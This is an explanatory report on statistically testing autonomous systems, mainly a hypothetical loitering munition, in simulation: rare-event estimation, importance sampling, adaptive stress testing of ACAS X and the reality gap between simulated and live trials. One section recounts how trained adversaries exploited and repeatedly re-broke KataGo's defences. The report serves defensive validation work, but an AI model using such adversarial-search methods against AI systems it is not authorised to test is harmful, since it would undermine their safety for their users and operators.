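### Situations that nobody listed

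Coverage is measured only over the factors that the testers listed. Suppose they cover all 2,625 pairs for the munition, always in fields without harvest machinery, and later add machinery as a sixteenth factor with five levels. That creates 375 new pairs. The old runs contain only the 75 with no machinery, so coverage falls from 100% to 90% although the tests haven't changed. The same could have happened with the drone that followed a dog into the woods, if its developers had added animals as a factor after testing.

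Rare situations matter because there are so many kinds of them, a pattern engineers call the long tail. If 10,000 kinds of scene, such as a carnival float or a burning hay wagon, each turn up once in a million searches, together they turn up in about one search in 100. A series of 2,995 searches would contain about 30 of these scenes and leave more than 9,900 kinds unseen.

Testers can estimate how often unseen kinds of situation will appear without knowing what they are. The statistician I. J. Good published the method, called Good-Turing estimation, in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. If N observations include n₁ kinds that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about n₁/N.

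Suppose analysts study recordings of 5,000 real searches and note the most unusual object in each. They find 340 kinds of object, 60 of which occur only once. The next search then has about a 1.2% chance (60 ÷ 5,000) of showing a new kind. This estimate comes from treating each recording in turn as the next search and checking whether its object is of a kind missing from the other 4,999, which is true for 60 of the recordings.

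If the munition attacked wrongfully in one in ten of the searches with a new kind of object, these searches alone would produce 1.2 wrongful attacks per 1,000 searches. The munition would then exceed its limit even if it made no mistakes in all other searches. Recording more searches reduces the share that contain a new kind of object, but only slowly when many kinds are rare. If another 5,000 recorded searches raised the number of kinds seen only once to 100, the estimated share would fall only from 1.2% to 1%.

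The estimate depends heavily on how the analysts define a kind of object. If they count red and green tractors separately, they will probably find more kinds that occur once and get a higher figure. The estimate also assumes that future searches resemble the recorded ones, so recordings from a training area at home may be of little use for a foreign city under bombardment. It doesn't measure how the munition will react to a new object, so the one in ten figure above is a guess.

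Above all, the recordings have to come from the real world. A simulator shows only the kinds of object that its builders put in. After enough simulated searches, every kind will have appeared more than once, and the formula will put the chance of seeing a new kind at zero. That estimate is correct for the simulator, but testers can't use it to judge how likely a weapon is to meet something new in war.

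### Whether simulation can address every condition

According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, simulation ensures comprehensive testing by "offering a solution to address all operational conditions and edge cases". The guidebook also describes how simulations that run faster than real time could examine a system over trillions of scenarios. At one second per run, 10,000 computers could complete a trillion runs in about three years. If each run used the munition's actual software and took 20 minutes to simulate a full search, the same computers would need 3,800 years.

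The same guidebook lists limitations that are hard to reconcile with covering everything. It warns that a simulator's assumptions may not represent the complexity of the real world, that detailed data for building the models may be scarce, and that testers who rely too much on simulation may meet surprises in actual use. It also describes the number of possible interactions between an autonomous system and the world as "unmanageably large", which it concludes effectively rules out comprehensive testing of the whole system. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, similarly concludes in slides on the department's companion guidebook for AI that evaluators will have to describe a system's capabilities, limitations and risks beyond the conditions they have tested.

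Testers can simulate almost any condition they think of, including ones that no range could stage safely, such as a crowd fleeing an exploding tank, and they can repeat the scene a thousand times. The sentence about edge cases is defensible if this is all it means, but wrong if it means that testers will think of every condition or have time to run them all. The sentence also conflicts with the guidebook's definition of coverage as the range of conditions "under which the system is understood". Repeating a scene a thousand times adds little to that understanding if real crowds move differently from the simulated one.

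## Searching the simulator for failures

A program can search the simulator for combinations of conditions that make the weapon fail, so testers don't have to think of them all themselves. It can vary everything the simulator lets it control, such as gusts, camera noise and the movements of vehicles. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* distinguishes three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how likely failure is. The program doesn't need the weapon's code for any of these aims, because it only sets the conditions and observes the result.

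### Why random runs are slow

Suppose the example munition makes a wrongful attack once in a million flights, where a flight is one 20-minute search of its area. In 100 million simulated flights drawn at random, testers can expect about 100 wrongful attacks. A count of rare, independent events typically varies by about its square root, here 10, so the estimated failure rate will typically be off by about 10%. In general, estimating a failure rate p with a typical relative error of r takes about 1 ÷ (p × r²) runs.

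Running 100 million flights in real time would take 10,000 copies of the simulator 139 days. The same copies would need about four days to run the three million failure-free flights that would show a failure rate below one in a million. Measuring a rate takes more flights than setting an upper limit on it because testers have to see about 100 failures, and nearly all flights have none. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, call direct random sampling both inefficient and inaccurate for rare failures.

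### Drawing dangerous scenarios more often

Importance sampling wastes fewer runs. Testers draw dangerous scenarios more often than they would occur in actual use, and then multiply each failure by a weight that corrects for this. The weight is the scenario's true probability divided by its probability in the test. Over n runs, the estimated failure rate is

(1 ÷ n) × [f(x₁) × p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + f(xₙ) × p(xₙ)/q(xₙ)]

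where x₁ is the scenario in the first run, f is 1 if the run ends in a wrongful attack and 0 if it doesn't, p is the scenario's probability in actual use, and q is its probability in the test.

Suppose the munition fails only when it encounters a snow-covered bus under a low sun. That scene occurs in one flight in 10,000, and the munition attacks the bus in one in 100 of those flights, so the true failure rate is one in a million. The testers put the scene into half of their simulated flights, so each failure has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. Of 20,000 simulated flights, about 10,000 contain the scene, and about 100 of those end in a wrongful attack. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 20,000, or one in a million. This estimate is about as precise as one from 100 million random flights, which is 5,000 times as many.

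The ideal test would contain only failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs in use. Every weight would then equal the true failure rate, so a single run would give that rate exactly. Nobody can design that test without already knowing all the failures. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), practical algorithms try to approximate it, which requires many examples of failure.

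If the assumed probabilities are wrong, the weights will be wrong too. For example, if the snowy scene really occurs in one flight in 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations won't reveal the error.

A failure that the testers didn't suspect is harder to notice. Suppose the munition also attacks harvesters at dusk, about five times in a million flights, which brings the true rate to six in a million. Only 10,000 of the test flights leave out the snowy bus, and there is a 95% chance that the harvester failure appears in none of them. The testers then report a rate of one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%. If they do see one harvester attack, its weight is about 2, or 10,000 times the weight of a bus attack, and the estimate jumps to about 100 in a million. Over many repetitions of the test, the estimates would average six in a million,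 but no single estimate would be close to that.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves that if the sampling misses an important region of failures, the estimate will probably be too low while its apparent error stays small. The test therefore has to make failures more common without leaving any kind of failure with an enormous weight, as *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) explains. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich and Krasowski (2026) propose an estimator with a mathematical limit on its likely error after a finite number of runs. They also examine how much of the failure region their runs reach, because methods that search for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of it.

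### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

In the snowy bus example, the testers chose which scene to make more common, but a neural network can learn to make that choice. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) describes simulated traffic built from recordings of ordinary driving, in which most cars behave normally. At selected moments, a network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the self-driving car under test. That probability is part of q, so the researchers can weight each crash by the same formula.

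The network learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), which is difficult here because almost every moment on the road is uneventful and gives it nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore discarded those moments from the training data. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on all the data did not.

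The tested car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives of 400 metres in ordinary simulated traffic, and about once in 310 in the learned traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million drives in ordinary traffic and about 91,000 in the learned traffic, 2,100 times fewer.

The team also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer simulated the surrounding traffic. These tests needed 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision that would have taken 25 million and 21 million drives in ordinary traffic. The researchers estimated the overall speed-up at 1,000 to 100,000 times.

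The method does speed up testing, but it doesn't measure how often the car will crash on public roads. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased because on average it equals the crash rate in their simulated ordinary traffic. If that traffic is unrealistic, the learned version produces the same wrong crash rate, but much faster. They varied the roads and the behaviour of other vehicles but left out conditions such as weather. One version of their training method also produced crash rates that were too low, which the team detected by comparing them with results from 234 million ordinary drives. A weapons team that uses this method because it can't do so many runs would lack that check. It would also have to supply p without anything comparable to the driving records.

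Researchers have kept looking for ways to give learning programs more feedback. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes measuring risk throughout a simulated drive, because crashes alone are too rare to guide learning well.

### Looking for the likeliest failure

A program that can set any conditions in a simulation can often cause a failure easily. In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a program learned to stop a simulated self-driving car mid-drive by filling the scene with dense fog. Developers may want to know this, but a failure in only a light mist would worry them more.

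Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, let a search algorithm control the disturbances at each step of a simulation and give each run a score:

- A run that ends in failure earns a fixed bonus.
- A run that doesn't end in failure loses points according to how far it was from failing. This lets the algorithm distinguish a near miss from an uneventful run.
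- Each disturbance adds the logarithm of its probability, which is a larger negative number for rarer disturbances.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the highest score is the most likely of those found. Suppose the munition hits a bus in two simulated runs, one with three moderate gusts that each have a probability of one in ten, and the other with one violent gust that has a probability of one in 100,000. If everything else is equal, the moderate gusts add 3 × ln(0.1), or −6.9, to the score and the violent gust adds ln(0.00001), or −11.5, so the algorithm reports the run with the moderate gusts.

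Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the choices it has tried. Most runs follow branches with good scores, but some try branches that have been explored less. Their version chooses random seeds, which the simulator turns into disturbances, so it works even when testers cannot see the internal state of the software under test, and engineers can replay any failure from its list of seeds.

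The team tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The algorithm found a failure in 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, and in 25 of 100 with three. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

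These percentages are not collision rates, because for each two-aircraft situation the algorithm had 2,000 attempts at steering the aircraft together, from positions already likely to bring them close. In a separate random simulation of about six million encounters, a later prototype had a near collision in about one in 5,700. The ACAS X team needed the random simulation to measure the risk and the search to show how the remaining near collisions could happen.

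In some of the three-aircraft failures, all three crews received the same instruction and flew at the same climb rate, so they stayed at similar heights as they converged. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases each of the three receives conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. Other failures were less informative, such as those in which a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft just as the two were about to pass. The simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots less likely to do this, so such failures should be even rarer than the simulation implied.

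Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and searched for disturbances that made only one of them fail. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 sequences that led to a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and 39 that did the reverse. Testers could use the same method on two versions of the munition's software to look for wrongful attacks that an update has introduced.

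### Scenarios written by language models

A search algorithm can only vary what its designers included. Language models might suggest additions, because they can draw on written accounts of past accidents. Duvvuru and colleagues gave their drone-testing system 205 reports of real incidents, and it looked up relevant ones before drafting a scenario. It wrote 25 scenarios covering search and rescue, deliveries and three other uses. Two of the researchers independently rated every scenario relevant and useful, and every script passed the automatic checks.

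The raters also noticed that many scenarios were variations on one idea. A drone might avoid obstacles over flooded ground in one scenario and in smoke in another. The ratings measure whether the scenarios look sensible to experienced developers, not how many faults they expose.

Agrawal and colleagues propose a loop in which each failure leads to new tests. For example, a drone might lose sight of a missing hiker near dense trees, in gusty wind and with poor satellite navigation. A language model would then read the recording and suggest follow-up tests with stronger gusts, a different path for the hiker or an earlier loss of navigation. The design is at an early stage and has no test results, and Agrawal and colleagues list how to choose the next test and when to stop among the open problems.

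For weapons testing, such models are probably most useful for suggesting more things to vary. A model that has read about the drone and the dog may suggest animals to a team that had forgotten them. But testers usually can't say how likely the model was to write a given scenario, or how often that scenario occurs in use. Without both numbers, they can't weight the results to estimate a failure rate.

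### Opponents that beat Go programs

Experiments on the board game Go show that a determined search can find failures even in a system with an excellent record. KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents, which they call adversaries, solely to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. They could feed any position to KataGo's network and see its output, but they couldn't look inside the network.

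The researchers' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. After the researchers added a rule against passing too soon, it lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, which wins differently. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

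This second adversary won 97% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still loses to amateurs, because it is a poor Go player that has learned to exploit one weakness. The trick is also simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the recorded games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

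In response, KataGo's developer added positions with the ring trick to its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retrained that adversary against a defended version and raised its win rate from 0% to as much as 92%, using 8% of the computing that had gone into the defence. They also tested two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, and in the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another type, the vision transformer.

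| Go program | Positions examined per move | Games won by an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained against the trick, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with further such training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

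Looking further ahead usually makes a program harder to beat, so the rows don't rank the defences exactly. None of the three defences stopped a newly trained adversary, but they did make attacks require more computation. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any fixed attack takes little computation, and they think that training against a much larger variety of attacks might eventually work.

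These results show that a system with high average skill can still have a weakness that an opponent can exploit repeatedly. KataGo had been public since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals had used it heavily, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. A tester who drew ordinary games at random would have had little chance of finding them. The experiments don't establish that an opponent could exploit a weapon's image recognition as reliably, and an enemy may not get such free access to the software. But the weapon's own testers do have access, so they can train an adversary against it first.

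### Found failures and empty searches

A failure that a search finds does occur in the simulator, but it may be an artefact, caused by the simulator's own flaws. Search algorithms are prone to finding artefacts because their score rises with any failure, whatever the cause. If simulated snow makes a bus look more like a tank than real snow does, the algorithm will probably concentrate on snowy buses. Testers have to check each important failure by other means, such as parking a snow-covered bus on a test range and recording it with the real camera. This problem doesn't arise in Go, because the rules define the whole game and a win in the researchers' experiments would also count as a win anywhere else.

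A search that finds a failure also doesn't show how often that failure would occur in use. If a search needs 2,000 runs to produce one wrongful attack, the rate in use isn't one in 2,000, because the algorithm chose those runs for their danger. Testers should leave such runs out of failure-rate estimates unless they can weight each run by how likely it is in use compared with how likely the search was to choose it.

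If a search finds no failures, testers learn only that this algorithm didn't find one with the search budget it had and the conditions it could vary. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft situations, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether a near collision was impossible or the algorithm had missed it. Mathematical proofs can rule out failures throughout a model, but Lee and colleagues point out that these methods are hard to apply to large systems and often require a simplified model.

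In the Go experiments, one search for failures made the final program look much more robust than it was. After the nine rounds of attack and defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary against that program. It won only 4% of games when the program examined 4,096 positions per move, and further training didn't help. But the adversary from the ninth round won 42% of games against the same program, even when the program examined 16 times as many positions. Some versions from earlier rounds had also looked robust because the adversaries trained against them had stopped improving, and the ninth-round adversary beat those versions too.

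A search that finds nothing is more reassuring if it would probably have found a fault that was there. Suppose testers think there is an even chance that the munition has a serious fault. If their search finds such faults 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 17%. If it finds them 20% of the time, the chance is still 44%. Testers can estimate the search's success rate by planting faults in copies of the software, for example by training one copy to attack buses at dusk, and counting how many the search finds. The estimate is likely to be too high, since testers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

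## How well simulated results match real ones

A simulator can mislead testers by showing failures that don't happen in reality or by missing failures that do. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls these false alarms and false confidence. False alarms waste engineers' time, but false confidence can result in a dangerous weapon entering service. To find out how far to trust a simulator, testers have to use it to predict the results of live trials, then hold the trials and compare the results.

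### Predicting a live trial

Suppose the testers are checking how well the simulator predicts the distance at which the example munition recognises a tank in light fog. Before any live flight, they write down the prediction and the largest error they would accept. In 1,000 simulated approaches, the munition recognises the tank at an average of 620 metres, with a standard deviation (a measure of scatter) of 40 metres.

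They then fly ten live approaches in similar fog, without a warhead. The average is 560 metres, with a standard deviation of 80 metres. The simulator's average is therefore about 60 metres too high, but with only ten flights, the 95% confidence interval for that error is wide, from 3 to 117 metres.

The scatter also matters. If the simulator's scatter of 40 metres were right, a set of ten flights would vary this widely less than once in 10,000 times. If the munition needs 450 metres to line up its dive and the distances follow a bell curve, the simulator predicts that it will recognise the tank too late in about one approach in 94,000, while the live figures suggest about one in 12. Correcting only the average and keeping the simulated scatter would give about one in 340. A 10% error in the average can accompany a much larger error in the rate of rare events, because that rate depends on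 the edges of the distribution.

The engineers then look for the cause. They might find that real fog drifts in patches while the simulated fog is uniform. They change the simulator, make a new prediction and fly new approaches to check it. They can't reuse the ten old flights, because they adjusted the simulator to fit them. DoD Manual 5000.102 (2024), which sets the Pentagon's rules for simulations that stand in for live data in operational and live-fire tests, forbids validating a simulation with data used to create, fit or train it.

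Statisticians usually write the relationship between a simulator and reality in a form that Kennedy and O'Hagan made standard in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001):

real outcome = simulator output + discrepancy + noise

or y(x) = η(x) + δ(x) + ε, where x stands for the conditions of the trial. In the fog example, the simulator's output η averages 620 metres, the estimated discrepancy δ is −60 metres, and the noise ε is the scatter between one flight and the next. More simulated runs give a more precise value of η but no information about δ. The manual makes the same distinction between statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as testers collect more samples, and systematic uncertainty, which doesn't. It requires estimates of both.

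Testers also have to plan enough live flights to detect an error large enough to matter. With a scatter of 80 metres, they need about 56 flights for an 80% chance of detecting a 30-metre discrepancy, and ten flights give them only about a 20% chance. A finding of "no significant difference" after ten flights would therefore be weak evidence that the simulator was accurate to within 30 metres.

### Why accreditation covers only a stated use and region

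The gap between simulated and real results varies with the conditions, so live trials reveal it only for conditions like their own. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared a small robot car with its simulated copy under identical steering commands. The simulated car's right turns were 14% too tight, a difference that could be due to chance, but its left turns were 45% too tight. The researchers suspect that the simulator's builders had tuned it on right turns. A team that checked only right turns might well have approved the simulator for left turns too.

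This is why the manual limits accreditation to a stated use and a region of the "operational envelope", the range of conditions in which troops will use the weapon. The accrediting organisation must set the acceptable uncertainty when validation planning begins, before anyone knows how the simulator will perform. Live and simulated trials must run under the same conditions and should cover as much of the envelope as possible. The manual recommends space-filling designs, which spread test points across the envelope. It also requires a statistical calculation of how much data is enough, such as the one that gave 56 flights.

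The stated use matters because different uses depend on different outputs. If the testers corrected the simulated fog and showed that the simulator predicts recognition distance well, they still wouldn't know whether it predicts how often the munition mistakes a harvester for a tank. They would have to validate that output separately.

Where testers have no live data, the manual's rules on extrapolation apply. They should plan their live trials so that they have to extrapolate as little as possible, and report results from untested regions together with their limitations. In some cases, the lack of live data may rule out accreditation for that region altogether. The manual allows several partial substitutes:

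- Testers may extrapolate with a physical law or other well-established knowledge, provided that they quantify the uncertainty.
- They may compare the simulator with a more detailed one, ask experts to review it, or measure how strongly its results depend on each assumption.
- They may validate parts of the simulator separately, along with the connections between them.

The equations of flight can justify extending a flight model validated in a 10-metre-a-second wind to one of 12, but testers have no comparable basis for predicting how a recognition network tested on bare ground will respond to snow. Expert review is also a poor substitute, because people recognise a snow-covered bus as a bus and may not notice what makes the network classify it as a tank. The rules are sensible, but for a learned component they leave a large range of conditions that testers can cover only with live data.

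### Rare failures and small numbers of live trials

Suppose the munition makes 100 wrongful attacks in a million simulated searches. Its failure rate in the simulator is then one in 10,000, give or take about 20%. If the testers also fly 30 live searches and see no wrongful attack, the zero-failure calculation rules out only real failure rates above 9.5%, which is 950 times the simulated rate.

| Real rate of wrongful attacks | Chance that 30 live searches are all clean |
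|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 74% |
| 1 in 10 | 4% |

A munition that met its limit of one wrongful attack per 1,000 searches would probably pass the live trials, but so would one that made wrongful attacks ten times as often. Ruling out a real rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 live searches without a wrongful attack, or 60 years of testing at two flights a day, 250 days a year. The live trials therefore can't directly confirm the simulated rate, however many simulated runs there are.

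Testers can check the simulator against live results for events that lead up to a wrongful attack but are more common, such as mislabeling an object. Suppose the munition passes about 40 vehicles and other large objects in each search, so it labels 1,200 objects in 30 live searches. If the simulator predicts that it will mislabel 2% of them, the testers should see about 24 errors. If they see 60, the real error rate is between about 3.8% and 6.4%, and the simulator is clearly too easy. (The margin would be wider if the errors clustered in a few searches.) But the testers would still have to rely on the simulator to estimate how often a wrong label leads to an attack.

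Testers can also stage the scenes in which the simulated munition failed. Suppose it attacks a snow-covered bus in half of its simulated approaches from the south. If the real munition did the same, the chance of ten live approaches without an attack would be only 1 in 1,024. Ten such approaches would therefore be strong evidence that the simulated fault was a false alarm, provided that the staged scene matched the simulated one. A single attack would confirm that the fault is real.

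False confidence is much harder to detect this way. Any real failures that the simulator misses are among the 999,900 searches it scored as clean, and testers can repeat only a few of those on a range. If they repeat only the simulated failures, they will gradually remove the false alarms but learn almost nothing about what the simulator leaves out.

### Comparisons with model cars

Model cars allow well-controlled comparisons, because researchers can copy a whole indoor track into a simulator and let the real car crash. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) used a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre track. Three neural networks each steered it from camera images. The researchers altered the images with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. That gave 285 pairs of simulated and real laps, which they scored for how badly the car left the track.

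The simulated and real cars scored the same in 165 pairs (58%). The real car did worse in 76 pairs (27%) and the simulated car in 44 (15%). Changes in brightness or contrast made a particularly large difference, driving the simulated car off the track for good in 21 of 45 laps and the real car in 36.

For a weapons tester, simulated passes matter more than overall agreement. The researchers followed up 86 tests in which the simulated car had stayed on the track. In 25 of them, or 29%, the real car left the track, and in 21 of those it couldn't get back. The tests were deliberately difficult, and easier ones would probably give fewer false passes. The team also trained separate sets of networks on simulated and real images, so some of the difference may come from the networks rather than the simulator.

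Adversarial examples produced the opposite error. The researchers added a pattern designed to make the car steer the wrong way. In 36 pairs of laps, the real car did better than the simulated one in 16 and never did worse. They think noise in real images disrupts the pattern. They conclude that developers can test such attacks reliably in simulators alone, but they tried only one method of attack, so this seems too strong a conclusion for a weapon. Together, the results also mean testers can't correct a simulator with a single factor, because it may be too easy for one kind of test and too hard for another.

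The choice of measurement can also hide a discrepancy. The simulated and real cars had statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles, but the real car followed a more jagged path. A team that compared only steering angles would have wrongly concluded that the simulator matched the real car.

The same study suggests a way to choose live trials. The researchers measured each network's uncertainty during the simulated laps by repeating its predictions with parts of the network randomly switched off. Among the 86 tests that the simulated car passed, repeating only the 42 with higher uncertainty would have caught 21 of the 25 real failures. A random choice of 42 tests would have caught about 12. Munition testers could use this method to look for false confidence, but it won't help when the network mislabels an image without any sign of uncertainty.

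### Finding the source of the discrepancy

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco went further and tried to find out which part of the simulation was at fault. They tested a small car with two kinds of driving software. One was a single network that turned camera images into steering commands. The other was a modular system that located obstacles with a laser-type depth sensor and then planned a path. Each drove in four set-ups:

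- a simulation of everything
- a real car that received simulated sensor data
- a real car whose real sensor data had virtual objects added (mixed reality)
- a real car among real obstacles

On the easiest course, neither system failed in any set-up. The table gives the failures in the cases where the set-ups disagreed.

| Software and course | All simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality | All real |
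|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On the same course, one system failed in simulation but not on the real car, while the modular system failed on the real car but not in simulation. The numbers are small. A split of five failures to none would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but a split of four to none in eight runs each would arise about 8% of the time. A further experiment makes the modular result more convincing. When the researchers gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car's failures disappeared and its path nearly matched the simulated one. The error therefore came from the sensing, which was more accurate in the simulator than on the real car.

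Mixed reality matched the real results best, probably because it kept the real sensor's imperfections. Weapons testers can use it too, but any tank they add to the picture is still simulated. This matters because the munition's most dangerous errors depend on how tanks and buses look.

### Comparisons with drones

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) tested software for search-and-rescue drones by changing the flight mode at awkward moments, such as when a human pilot takes control during take-off. The researchers ran 11,160 simulated tests in 248 hours and sorted the 77 failures into 11 kinds. Three kinds turned out to be mistakes in the scoring rules. The team judged the other eight genuine and chose six of them to test on a real six-rotor drone.

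The simulated tests were valuable because the drone's developers had found only one of the eight faults in 18 months of simulation and hundreds of real flights. The researchers left one failure out of the flight tests because they couldn't control satellite reception outdoors, and another because it might have crashed the drone. Weapons testers will often have the same problem, since the failures they most want to confirm are among the most dangerous to stage.

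Faults can also exist only in the real drone, like the recurring take-off fault that *HIFuzz* describes. *HIFuzz* also mentions race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first, as a type of fault that may appear only in the real world.

Obstacle-avoiding drones tend to do worse in real flight than in simulation. *AvoidBench* (2023) compared simulated and real courses of similar difficulty, and the simulated results were always better. In *LiDAR-based drone navigation with reinforcement learning* (2023), researchers trained a drone among simple geometric shapes and then flew it through a real forest 25 times. They counted 80% of the flights as successful, but the drone got through without hitting a tree in only 52%, so the success rate depends on how testers score a collision.

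Few comparisons of this kind exist. The 2026 review of the reality gap covered 235 studies of automated driving, of which only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Another 91 reported no physical equipment, and 23 gave no measurement of their results. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues warn that making one part of a simulator more realistic doesn't show that simulated and physical tests will give the same verdict. A contractor's evidence that its simulated images look more lifelike should therefore count for little without evidence about the weapon's decisions.

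### Checking one simulator against another

Testers who can't afford many live trials can repeat their tests in a second simulator. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) did this for a driver-assistance system in two commercial simulators. Of three scores for how dangerous a situation was, one agreed closely between the simulators, another mostly agreed and the last often didn't. The researchers suspect that scores agree less when they depend on parts that each company models differently, such as sensors. If they are right, simulators may also disagree about weapons that recognise targets, because those weapons' decisions depend heavily on the simulated sensor.

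*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* recommends rerunning at least the final list of failures in a second simulator, since many failures occur in only one. *SimFusion* (2026) combines a fast, crude simulator with a slower, more detailed one. Because the crude simulator was unreliable, the researchers checked every failure it produced in the detailed one. Such a check removes many false alarms but can't reveal a failure that neither simulator produces.

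Researchers can also combine two simulators to make a prediction. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combined the results of two general-purpose driving simulators and got results close to those of a digital twin, a simulator built to copy one particular vehicle, here a model car. This is useful when no digital twin exists, but the digital twin is itself a simulator and may share errors with the other two.

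Two simulators that each miss 30% of real faults will together miss only 9% if their misses are independent, but 30% if they miss the same faults. The true figure is probably in between, because simulators often share game engines, vehicle models and unrealistically clean images. Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement. When two simulators disagree about a scene, at least one must be wrong, so that scene is a good candidate for a live trial.

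### A racing drone trained in simulation

Some learning systems trained in simulation have performed very well in reality. Swift, a drone that researchers in Zurich trained mainly in a simulator, raced three human champions on a real track with seven gates. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) report in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* that Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, about half a second faster than the best human time.

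The method depended on measuring the discrepancy. The researchers first trained Swift by trial and error in simulation, then flew the real drone around the track while external cameras recorded its true position and movement. From these recordings, they measured the errors in the drone's own position estimates and the differences between its motion and the simulator's predictions. They built statistical models of both errors, added them to the simulator and continued the training there. In the formula, this amounts to estimating δ on the track where the drone would race and adding it to η.

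Swift was also easier to simulate because the network that chose its manoeuvres received estimates of the drone's position and speed, not raw camera images. The simulator therefore didn't have to produce realistic images for that network. The munition's testers do need realistic images, because they want to know how the munition responds to them.

Four of Swift's ten losses followed a collision with the opponent and four followed a collision with a gate, so it crashed in about a third of its races while performing at champion level. That rate is acceptable in a sport where a crash means losing a race, but it is far higher than one failure in 1,000. The researchers had also measured the simulator's errors on the same track and in similar light, and an army usually can't survey its next battlefield this way.

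### From AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

The US air-combat programme also moved learned software from simulation to flight, but with a full-size fighter. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s armed with guns. Heron Systems' program won and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, who was also in a simulator, by five fights to none. The program always had its opponent's exact position. It won partly with head-on gun attacks, which training rules forbid human pilots to make because of the risk of collision.

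In December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A, the modified F-16 later used for Have Remy's missile-dodging tests. According to AFRL, they made 12 test flights against simulated opponents in 16 days. DARPA (2023) reported no major issues but some differences from the simulated results, as it had expected. It published no figures for those differences, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the simulator was.

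In September 2023, the aircraft flew against a real F-16 with a pilot aboard. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour (DefenseScoop, 2024). The Pentagon didn't say who won. Building up gradually let the team compare each stage with its predictions before trying something more dangerous.

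Edwards Air Force Base, where the aircraft flies, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. That is an impressively fast cycle of predicting, flying and revising. But because the software kept changing, the flights weren't 21 trials of the same system, so testers can't pool them to estimate the final version's failure rate. Even if they could, 21 flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 13%, at 95% confidence.

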